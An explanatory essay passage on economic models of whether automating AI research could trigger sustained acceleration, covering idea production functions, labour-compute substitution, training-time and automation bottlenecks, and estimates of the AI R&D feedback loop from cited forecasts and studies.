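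Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β had been zero and λ one, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the end as at the start. Moore's law, which people often cite as proof that a technology can improve exponentially for decades, held because Intel, Samsung and other companies kept raising their research effort.

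"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with research on better seeds. Yield growth per researcher fell by about 5 per cent a year, which means it halved roughly every 14 years. For cancer and heart disease, the paper compares the years of life gained through longer survival with the number of publications and clinical trials on each disease. The years gained per publication or trial showed a similar decline. In drug development, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its earlier level.

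The American economy as a whole follows the same pattern. Research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has been flat or falling.

These annual declines don't translate directly into values of β, because the technologies advanced at such different speeds. In steady growth, β equals λn/g. For chips, effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and density by 35 per cent, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 0.2. For the whole economy, effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year and productivity by about 1.4 per cent, which gives roughly 3. The effort needed to keep up the pace therefore rose by only 15 per cent with each doubling of chip density, but eightfold with each doubling of the economy's productivity.

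The gap matters a great deal for AI. If a laboratory's effort grows at 0.5 a year and λ is 1, the β for chips gives a long-run rate of progress of 2.5 a year, which doubles efficiency about every three months. The β for the economy gives a rate of 0.17, which doubles it about every four years. Cunningham and colleagues, who apply Jones's equation to algorithmic efficiency, report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress needs growing effort, unless some further feedback, such as AI doing research itself, makes up the difference. So β is probably above zero for AI as well, but that alone doesn't rule out very fast progress.

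The equation also allows for steady progress. The essay *Draft for comment* argues that people outside academic economics have misread the findings of Bloom and colleagues, which don't imply stagnation. Ideas for improving chips got harder to find for forty years, yet chips kept improving at the same rate.

### Disputes over what counts as ideas and effort

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions how it measures ideas. Ideas are getting harder to find if one idea means a given percentage improvement, but "why should that be the benchmark?" If we count transistors instead of doublings, chip research became far more productive. Density rose by a factor of several hundred thousand while effort rose by a factor of 18, so by the end each researcher was adding tens of thousands of times as many transistors a year as at the start.

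Both ways of counting are valid, but the percentage is usually the relevant one for AI forecasts, because forecasters measure progress in doublings of effective compute or of the time horizon. Someone studying how chip research helped computer users might reasonably prefer another unit.

Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* offers a different explanation for the economy-wide figures. As an economy grows, it makes a greater variety of products, and researchers spread out over them. Each product may then get no more research than before, so total research can rise without speeding up growth, even if ideas about any one product are as easy to find as ever. Studies of single products can test this. If the greater variety of products were the only problem, the same amount of research on corn should produce as much improvement as it used to. It produces less, which supports Bloom and colleagues'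 explanation.

Studies of single products may overstate how much harder research is becoming overall. Corn, wheat and silicon chips are old technologies whose easy improvements have probably been made, and research might be moving to younger fields where easy improvements remain. Bloom and colleagues also examined individual firms, which can move from one product to another, and found declining research productivity there too. This evidence is less direct than the transistor counts, because a firm that opens up a new field may get credit for only part of the resulting progress.

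Effort is at least as hard to measure as ideas. A chip company's research budget also pays for work on lower power consumption, cheaper manufacturing and new designs, which a measure of density doesn't capture. If spending on those aims grew faster than the rest, the 18-fold figure overstates how much harder it became to increase density. But only a very large error could account for the whole increase, and the same error would have to recur in the data on seeds and drugs.

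According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) find that about half of the apparent penalty for working in parallel arises because the most talented people go into research first, so a growing field recruits people who are less able on average. A company that runs more copies of an AI system doesn't have this problem, which suggests a λ closer to 1 for AI labour. But the copies would share the same blind spots, as Kokotajlo and Lifland noted when they lowered their multipliers.

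Researchers can observe only n and g, so a history of steady growth lets them estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the American economy if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Both pairs fit the past about equally well and imply nearly the same long-run growth. But a sudden tenfold increase in effort would at first speed up progress tenfold under the first pair and 5.6-fold under the second. Forecasters therefore cannot learn much from decades of gradual growth in research effort about the size of the burst that a sudden increase would produce.

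### Far outside the data

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the equation to ask what would happen to technology in general, including medicine, energy and materials, if AI supplied most of the world's research effort. In particular, they ask whether it would bring a century's worth of progress within a decade.

They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 and assume that human research effort normally grows by 4 per cent a year, which gives productivity growth of 1.25 per cent. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, effort has to jump to 21.5 times its present level. As in the laboratory example, the burst would fade after the jump alone. To hold the tenfold pace for ten years, effort must also grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, reaching about 620 times its present level by the end of the decade.

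MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to exceed that requirement easily. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs by the time AI as a whole matches the research labour of all human researchers. Efficiency still grows 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running AI systems doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. Solving the equation numerically, they find that technology reaches about 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the normal rate.

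Research effort in the scenario keeps growing far faster than ideas get harder to find, and under those conditions the equation does predict sustained rapid progress. The scenario therefore doesn't depend on extrapolating the burst that follows a single jump in effort. Its weak point is the shape of the equation, because a power such as R^0.75 keeps rising strongly however large R becomes. In the historical data, research effort rose about twentyfold over more than eighty years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same power to a ten-million-fold increase over ten years.

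In a footnote, they try a different shape, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Some research tasks are easy to divide among many workers, and others have to happen in sequence. A growing population of AI researchers would take on the divisible tasks first, and each further batch of researchers would find less that it could usefully do at the same time. To represent this, they make progress depend on the logarithm of effort:

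g = θ × ln(R)

Here θ is a constant. They choose the units of R so that a 1 per cent increase in effort today raises the rate of progress by 0.75 per cent, as in the original equation. They also leave out β, a choice that favours fast progress. The table compares the two shapes, with β set to zero in both.

| Research effort multiplied by | Speed of progress, power form | Speed of progress, logarithmic form |
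|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| 20 | 9.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million | 178,000 times | 13 times |

If effort only doubles, the two forms are very hard to tell apart in real data. If it grows ten-million-fold, they differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The historical record does include a twentyfold increase, but even that doesn't show which form is right, because the slow growth explained by crowding under the logarithmic form could also come from a higher β.

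Under the logarithmic form, productivity growth reaches 19.6 per cent a year, compared with a normal rate of 1.5 per cent, when effort is ten million times its starting level, which happens only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate until then, progress averages about seven times its normal pace, so the decade produces roughly 70 years' worth. Including β would lower that figure further. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this form "the case no longer seems clear".

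The other variation barely changes the result. It assumes that physical labour and laboratory equipment don't grow at all, and gives thinking a weight of 70 per cent in research, which is about the share of research spending that goes to labour. The initial jump in thinking then has to be 3.7 times larger to reach a tenfold pace, and thinking has to grow 43 per cent faster to sustain it. A ten-million-fold increase in thinking is easily enough for both. But this variation still uses the power form, in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment.

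MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They allow for physical obstacles by assuming that AI effort must grow ten times as much as their equation requires. That would be generous if the power form were roughly right at such scales. Under the logarithmic form, another tenfold increase in effort adds only 1.7 times normal speed to the rate of progress, whether effort starts at its present level or at a million times that.

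## Computing power, time and unautomated tasks as limits on research speed

AI would multiply some parts of research effort much more than others, although the calculations so far treat that effort as a single quantity. A company can start more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has chips to run them on. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) that OpenAI can generate per day by the roughly 500,000 that a model writes on research tasks that take a person a working day. Frontier companies, by comparison, employ thousands of human researchers.

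Labour could therefore grow a thousandfold or more while experiment compute hardly changes. How much this adds to research effort depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. Imperfect substitution reduces research effort before the diminishing returns in the idea production function apply, so it would slow research even if ideas never got harder to find.

### Three rules for ten times the labour

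Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute have equal shares, both powers are 0.5. Ten times the labour with the same chips then gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the research, and another tenfold increase multiplies it by 3.2 again. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With a power of one third instead of 0.5, ten times the labour gives 2.2 times the research.

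The Cobb-Douglas function assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Here, the elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory would raise its ratio of chips to researchers if chips became 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers.

Under Cobb-Douglas the elasticity is 1, so the two changes cancel out and chips keep the same share of the budget. With an elasticity above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so the laboratory shifts its budget towards whichever gets cheaper, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. With an elasticity below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits total output. At zero, the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

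A function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) lets the forecaster choose the figure. For an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, with both inputs starting at 1, the rule is

research = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

Ten times the labour gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times the research. Unlimited labour removes the first term and leaves 1 / 0.5, so research can never exceed twice its starting level unless the laboratory gets more chips.

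Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, the time a job takes is the sum of the times its parts take. Suppose AI speeds up 80 per cent of a 100-day project tenfold but does not speed up the rest. The project then takes 28 days (8 plus 20), so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. If the 80 per cent took no time, the project would still take 20 days.

| Rule, with experiment compute fixed | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
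|---|---|---|---|
| Research proportional to labour | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal shares | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| CES, elasticity 0.5, equal weights | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Amdahl's law, 80 per cent of the work sped up | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |

The CES row is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. With 80 per cent of the work sped up, Amdahl's law gives slightly more research than Cobb-Douglas at ten times the labour, but less than a sixth as much at a thousand times. A laboratory that has used only modest amounts of AI help may therefore have little evidence about which rule will hold later.

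The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027* depends heavily on the choice of elasticity. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, superhuman AI researchers supply 900 times as much labour, and the progress multiplier is 25. A Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares gives a multiplier of 30, so 25 is reasonable if the elasticity is about 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, a multiplier of 25 would be possible only if chips had a weight of 4 per cent or less.

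### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data gave them 27 observations, each of one laboratory in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and they measured how much more of it the laboratories used per employee in response. Their method relies on what the laboratories chose to buy and doesn't measure the progress that followed.

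They did the calculation in two ways. The baseline version measures research compute simply as an amount of computation and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes. With equal weights on the two, ten times the labour would give 4.6 times the research, and a thousand times the labour would give about 330 times.

The other version counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its best models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. A laboratory that has 300 units of computing power for research and uses 100 to train its models can run three full-scale experiments. If both amounts grow tenfold, it can still run only three. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would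 mean that extra labour adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

The answers differ because the two versions lead to opposite interpretations of the same spending. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. A unit of computation was getting cheaper, and buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for other things. But models grew so fast that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. When buyers spend a larger share on something despite its rising price, they presumably can't easily do without it.

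The answer therefore depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The baseline is the better guide if researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but labour alone will achieve little if they have to test ideas near full scale.

The data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a 2024 news report about OpenAI to assume that it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. An error in this ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates. The near-frontier version is especially vulnerable because its number of near-frontier experiments is derived from the assumption, not measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research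 and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

The baseline result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the difference between an elasticity slightly below 1 and one well above it is decisive for whether an intelligence explosion can occur.

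Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's informal poll of safety researchers is a small piece of evidence of this sort. The researchers expected to work at 60 per cent of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing power. Equal-share Cobb-Douglas predicts 32 per cent, and the CES rule with an elasticity of 0.5 predicts 18 per cent. The answers suggest that computing power matters less than either rule implies, although safety research often needs less of it than frontier research does.

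More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes the central figure from an earlier Epoch AI model and leaves out experiment compute. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham review possible bottlenecks, including experiments, training compute and data. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

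### Getting more from the same chips

People who doubt that chips will hold research back often argue that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If researchers can predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Researchers already do some of this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the computation used to train it. Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws as evidence that researchers can extrapolate from very small experiments.

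However, laboratories have had scaling laws for years, so their existing spending already reflects them. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate, however good, doesn't change their estimate of the elasticity or the conditions for an intelligence explosion. For extrapolation to make a difference, AI would have to keep getting better at it.

Some improvements also barely show up in small tests. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms have made the main stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at frontier scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when training uses a lot of computation, so a laboratory that relied only on small experiments might have undervalued it.

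Another reply is that AI will reduce the computing power that experiments need. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind mentioned by Whitfill and Wu, offers some direct evidence: it found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. But general improvements in efficiency help with the final model as well as the experiments. If better algorithms double what a laboratory can get from each chip, its next model will also be twice as large in effective compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. The laboratory still gains if it can learn enough from experiments at today's scale, but the two estimates differ on whether it can. Savings that apply only to experiments, such as losing fewer runs to bugs, would avoid this problem, but the figures for them in *AI 2027* were the forecasters' own guesses.

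AI could also choose better experiments, and the evidence for this is more encouraging. Anthropic compared its Claude models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a separate study in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

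Neither result shows how much computing power better choices would save. If one experiment in five currently leads to an improvement, perfect choices would produce five times as many improvements from the same chips. To gain more than that, AI would need to come up with better ideas, not just pick the best of the existing ones. The evidence on whether it can is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in the taste and execution of AI systems doing research.

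AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was probably very small at the start, but if it keeps growing, running these models will compete with experiments for the same hardware.

### Waiting for results

Some research takes time no matter how many people or chips are available. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important example, since they can take three months or more. Suppose a laboratory spends three months on research and three months training each new model, one after the other. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3 months, so the laboratory produces new models only 1.8 times as often.

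While one model trains, the laboratory could look for more improvements for the next, which would make each step larger. But it would have to do that work with its existing AI, because the better AI researcher won't be available until training ends. A long training run therefore delays the feedback from one generation to the next.

Experiments can also depend on one another. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, points out that in many fields even the best experts have to work by trial and error, using each result to design the next test. If each experiment takes a week, a sequence of ten takes ten weeks, whether there are ten researchers or ten thousand. Extra researchers can pursue other sequences at the same time, but those also need chips.

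Developers can get round long training runs by giving a finished model further training or better tools instead of repeating the expensive main run. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that found significant gains from such methods. More efficient training would also help. If a laboratory needed half as much computation to reach a given capability, a three-month run would take six weeks on the same chips, though the laboratory would still wait three months if it used the saved computation to train a more capable model.

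Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far waiting time limits progress, and say it is unclear how much these workarounds can achieve. The three-month figure shows that the delay exists, but forecasters also need to know how much of a new model's improvement has to wait for the next main run.

### Tasks that resist automation

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, examines what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some research tasks but can't do others. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth equation appeared earlier.) In his model, a research organisation divides a fixed budget between tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. His main example uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, and starts with a third of the budget going to machines.

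If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by a factor of only 2.25. Human tasks accounted for two-thirds of the cost, so removing the other third makes research 1.5 times as productive. Spending the savings on more people gives another factor of 1.5.

Automating human tasks matters much more. If infinitely productive AI takes over a quarter of them, research can become at most four times as fast. The limit rises to nine times if AI takes over half of the tasks, and to 225 times if it takes over 90 per cent. Jones concludes that a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over roughly half of human research tasks, however well it performs them. If AI takes over 80 per cent, the same acceleration requires machines to become only about ten times as productive as they were at the start.

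These limits assume that money can move freely to wherever it is most useful. If the organisation couldn't shift any spending or staff, the limit at 90 per cent would be 15 instead of 225. AI companies can move researchers to new work fairly quickly, but when they are short of chips that nobody can deliver this year, their limit may be closer to 15.

The elasticity of 0.5 has some empirical support. Jones and a co-author had studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found complementarity in all of them, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. That study looked at different combinations of people, though, so applying it to people and machines is an extrapolation. Jones also observes that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced nearly that fast.

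He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research is hard to place on this scale because it happens almost entirely on computers but needs many experiments.

Tadepalli applies a similar model to AI research and is more optimistic about automation. He ranks research tasks by how long they take people, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to humans. With his elasticity of 0.61, this raises the ceiling on research output about tenfold each time. In 85 per cent of his simulations, the human share of the work shrinks fast enough not to prevent a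 self-sustaining acceleration.

Tadepalli's forecast is weakest in assuming that longer tasks are always harder for AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers about as long. If the tasks left to humans are hard for some other reason, such as unclear goals or slow feedback, AI systems with longer time horizons won't automate them at the rate Tadepalli expects. Newman's objection to *AI 2027* was partly about such tasks.

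The list of tasks that research requires may also grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which AI keeps automating parts of research, but people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research could still become very fast, but human labour would remain essential. The workshop participants couldn't agree on how to test for such limits in advance. If nobody has seen a serious bottleneck yet, there may not be one, or AI may not have reached it.

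Uneven automation could by itself produce a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others, and they call the result a growth spurt. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation in a training run, and AI cuts the computation needed for one of them to a tenth. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved process needed no computation at all, efficiency would only double. Progress would be rapid while AI was improving that process, then slow to the rate at which the other process improves.

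Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts in work where checking results takes few resources, such as reducing the cost of running a model. They expect smaller boosts in designing new model architectures, where testing an idea takes a lot of resources.

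## When AI's contribution to research can keep progress accelerating

A single jump in research effort produces a burst of progress that fades. People who expect a lasting acceleration reply that better AI keeps adding to the effort. If so, whether progress slows depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than its problems get harder.

Chan and colleagues expect a fully automated research workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years if efficiency keeps improving at its current pace. They report that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

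### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research on a fixed stock of chips. If new algorithms halve the computation needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If they halve the computation needed to train a model, the laboratory can train a more capable one instead. Chan and colleagues assume that each doubling of training efficiency is then worth a doubling in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. In both cases, research effort is proportional to efficiency:

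R = kA

where k is a constant. Putting this into Jones's equation, g = R^λ × A^(−β), gives

g = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. Each doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

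| r | Progress | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Fades | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 10 years |
| 1 | Stays constant | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Accelerates | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

This r is the same quantity as the returns to research effort in *AI 2027*. If doubling the total effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, the workforce grows by more than the next doubling requires. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1, because computers and algorithms have physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

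### What the historical record implies for r

When effort grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λn/β, so r is that rate divided by the growth rate of effort. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for computer chip density and about a third for the American economy. Chip density didn't accelerate on its own, despite its high r, because denser chips contributed only a small part of the research on the next generation.

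Eth and Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, compared how quickly efficiency doubled in particular areas of software with how quickly research inputs grew. Tadepalli's list of published estimates gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in the same year, estimated λ and β for three subfields of AI, measuring labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central values of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent intervals were 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. Only the language model estimate clearly points to acceleration, because its whole interval is above 1. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

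Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation.

That date is less certain than the finding that r exceeds 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that crowding keeps λ at 1 or below. With the same r but a λ of 0.75, the tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months. If efficiency also initially triples every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, the speed-up takes more than four years.

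If r stayed the same, each doubling would also take less time than the last, and infinitely many would have taken place by about 19 months after full automation. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that efficiency can't become infinite at a fixed date unless the generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the tenth doubling would take about 12 days, although a large training run now takes three months or more. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so ruling out an infinite result doesn't rule out acceleration.

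### Growing computing power in the estimates

Estimates of r come from years when laboratories were buying chips very quickly. A forecaster who counts only researchers as effort will credit them with progress that came from the extra chips, and will therefore overestimate r.

Suppose a field's efficiency triples in a year while its staff doubles and its experiment compute grows 3.3-fold. Efficiency has doubled about 1.6 times and staff once, so measuring effort by staff alone gives an r of 1.6. If staff and experiment compute deserve equal weight, effort has grown 2.6-fold and r is 1.2. But on fixed chips, doubling the AI workforce adds only half a doubling of effort. Progress then accelerates only if half of r exceeds 1, and here it is about 0.6. The same history therefore supports either acceleration or fading, depending on whether the forecaster counts experiment compute as part of research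 effort.

Some better algorithms also need more chips before they help much. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work equally well at any scale contributed only about a 2.6-fold improvement. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might have missed most of the rest. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their employers kept paying for larger runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

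Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the main stage of training, so they miss gains from later training and better tools. Counting AI systems as a number of average researchers may also undervalue them, because even a very large group of average researchers may never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

The condition r > 1 applies to a laboratory in which AI does all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore analyse the current feedback loop by multiplying three elasticities: the response of efficiency to research effort (r), the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. Each elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If the product is above 1, a 1 per cent improvement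 in efficiency leads to a further improvement of more than 1 per cent, and progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips.

They set r at 1 because efficiency, staff and computing power had each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the ECI, which has risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute. For the product to reach 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must add about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

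To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. The product of the elasticities is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

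A loop of this strength would still speed up progress considerably. A 1 per cent improvement leads to another 0.56 per cent, which leads to 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If outside inputs kept growing at their usual rate, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times the pace those inputs could produce alone. The multiple would be five with a product of 0.8 and ten with a product of 0.9. Progress could therefore stay far above its old trend without the loop crossing the threshold, as long as the laboratory kept adding staff and chips.

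The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overstated their gains, and speeding up staff doesn't raise research effort by the same factor when experiments also need chips. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, but they cite an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold when all stages of training are included. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, so a true figure of 9 per cent would exceed it.

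### Why the loop may strengthen and then stall

Averaging over 16 points also hides any change in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, each would have added about 17 per cent, enough to cross the threshold of about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models could do almost no useful research.

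AI's contribution to research can keep progress accelerating partly because laboratories spend more on AI labour as it becomes more useful. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, how much research effort rises with capability equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of better models relative to more copies. Existing estimates imply that a gain of one ECI point is worth the same as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. That gain adds about 1.5 to 3 per cent to a laboratory's research effort if the laboratory spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, and about 8 to 15 per cent if it spends half.

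No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the portion of research compute used for coding models suggests that the share has risen sharply, but it can't exceed 100 per cent. If one point is equivalent to only 16 per cent more copies, even a laboratory that spent its whole research budget on running AI would barely reach the threshold.

Revenue provides a slower feedback loop. Better AI brings in money, which buys chips for training and research. New data centres take years to build, whereas a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost immediately. Cunningham and colleagues show that the revenue loop can produce acceleration even when the loop through algorithms is too weak to do so by itself. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still finance most of their spending, so a change in investors' expectations could affect this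 loop more than a change in what the models can do.

The elasticities can fall as well as rise, so a burst of rapid progress can begin above the threshold and end below it. In the earlier example of two necessary training processes, cutting the one that AI improves by 10 per cent at first saves 5 per cent of the total computation. Once that process has shrunk to a tenth of its original size, another 10 per cent cut saves less than 1 per cent. If the product of the elasticities began at 1.2, it would by then have fallen to about 0.2. The laboratory's acceleration would have been self-sustaining for a while and then stopped being so, even though neither its AI nor its budget had declined.

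A spurt can also end when AI reaches a natural limit on improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much more room to improve, so the length of a spurt depends on which algorithms AI is improving.

An experiment by METR shows that the returns to AI labour can fall quickly, even after large early gains. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so we can't tell from them how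 soon the same thing would happen at a frontier laboratory.

### Chan and Naam on the same model

Chan and colleagues cite this model to support their view that newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold. Naam (2026), a novelist and technology forecaster, uses it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that self-sustaining acceleration is still far away. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

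With Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, the loop would need to be only 1.8 times as strong. But the gap is as large as Naam's if faster staff raise research effort only in proportion to labour's share of costs, which is a third by one estimate. The table shows how many times as strong the loop would need to be, assuming the gain was spread over the same 16 ECI points.

| How much faster AI makes staff | Research speeds up by the same factor | Labour accounts for a third of research |
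|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 10.7 |

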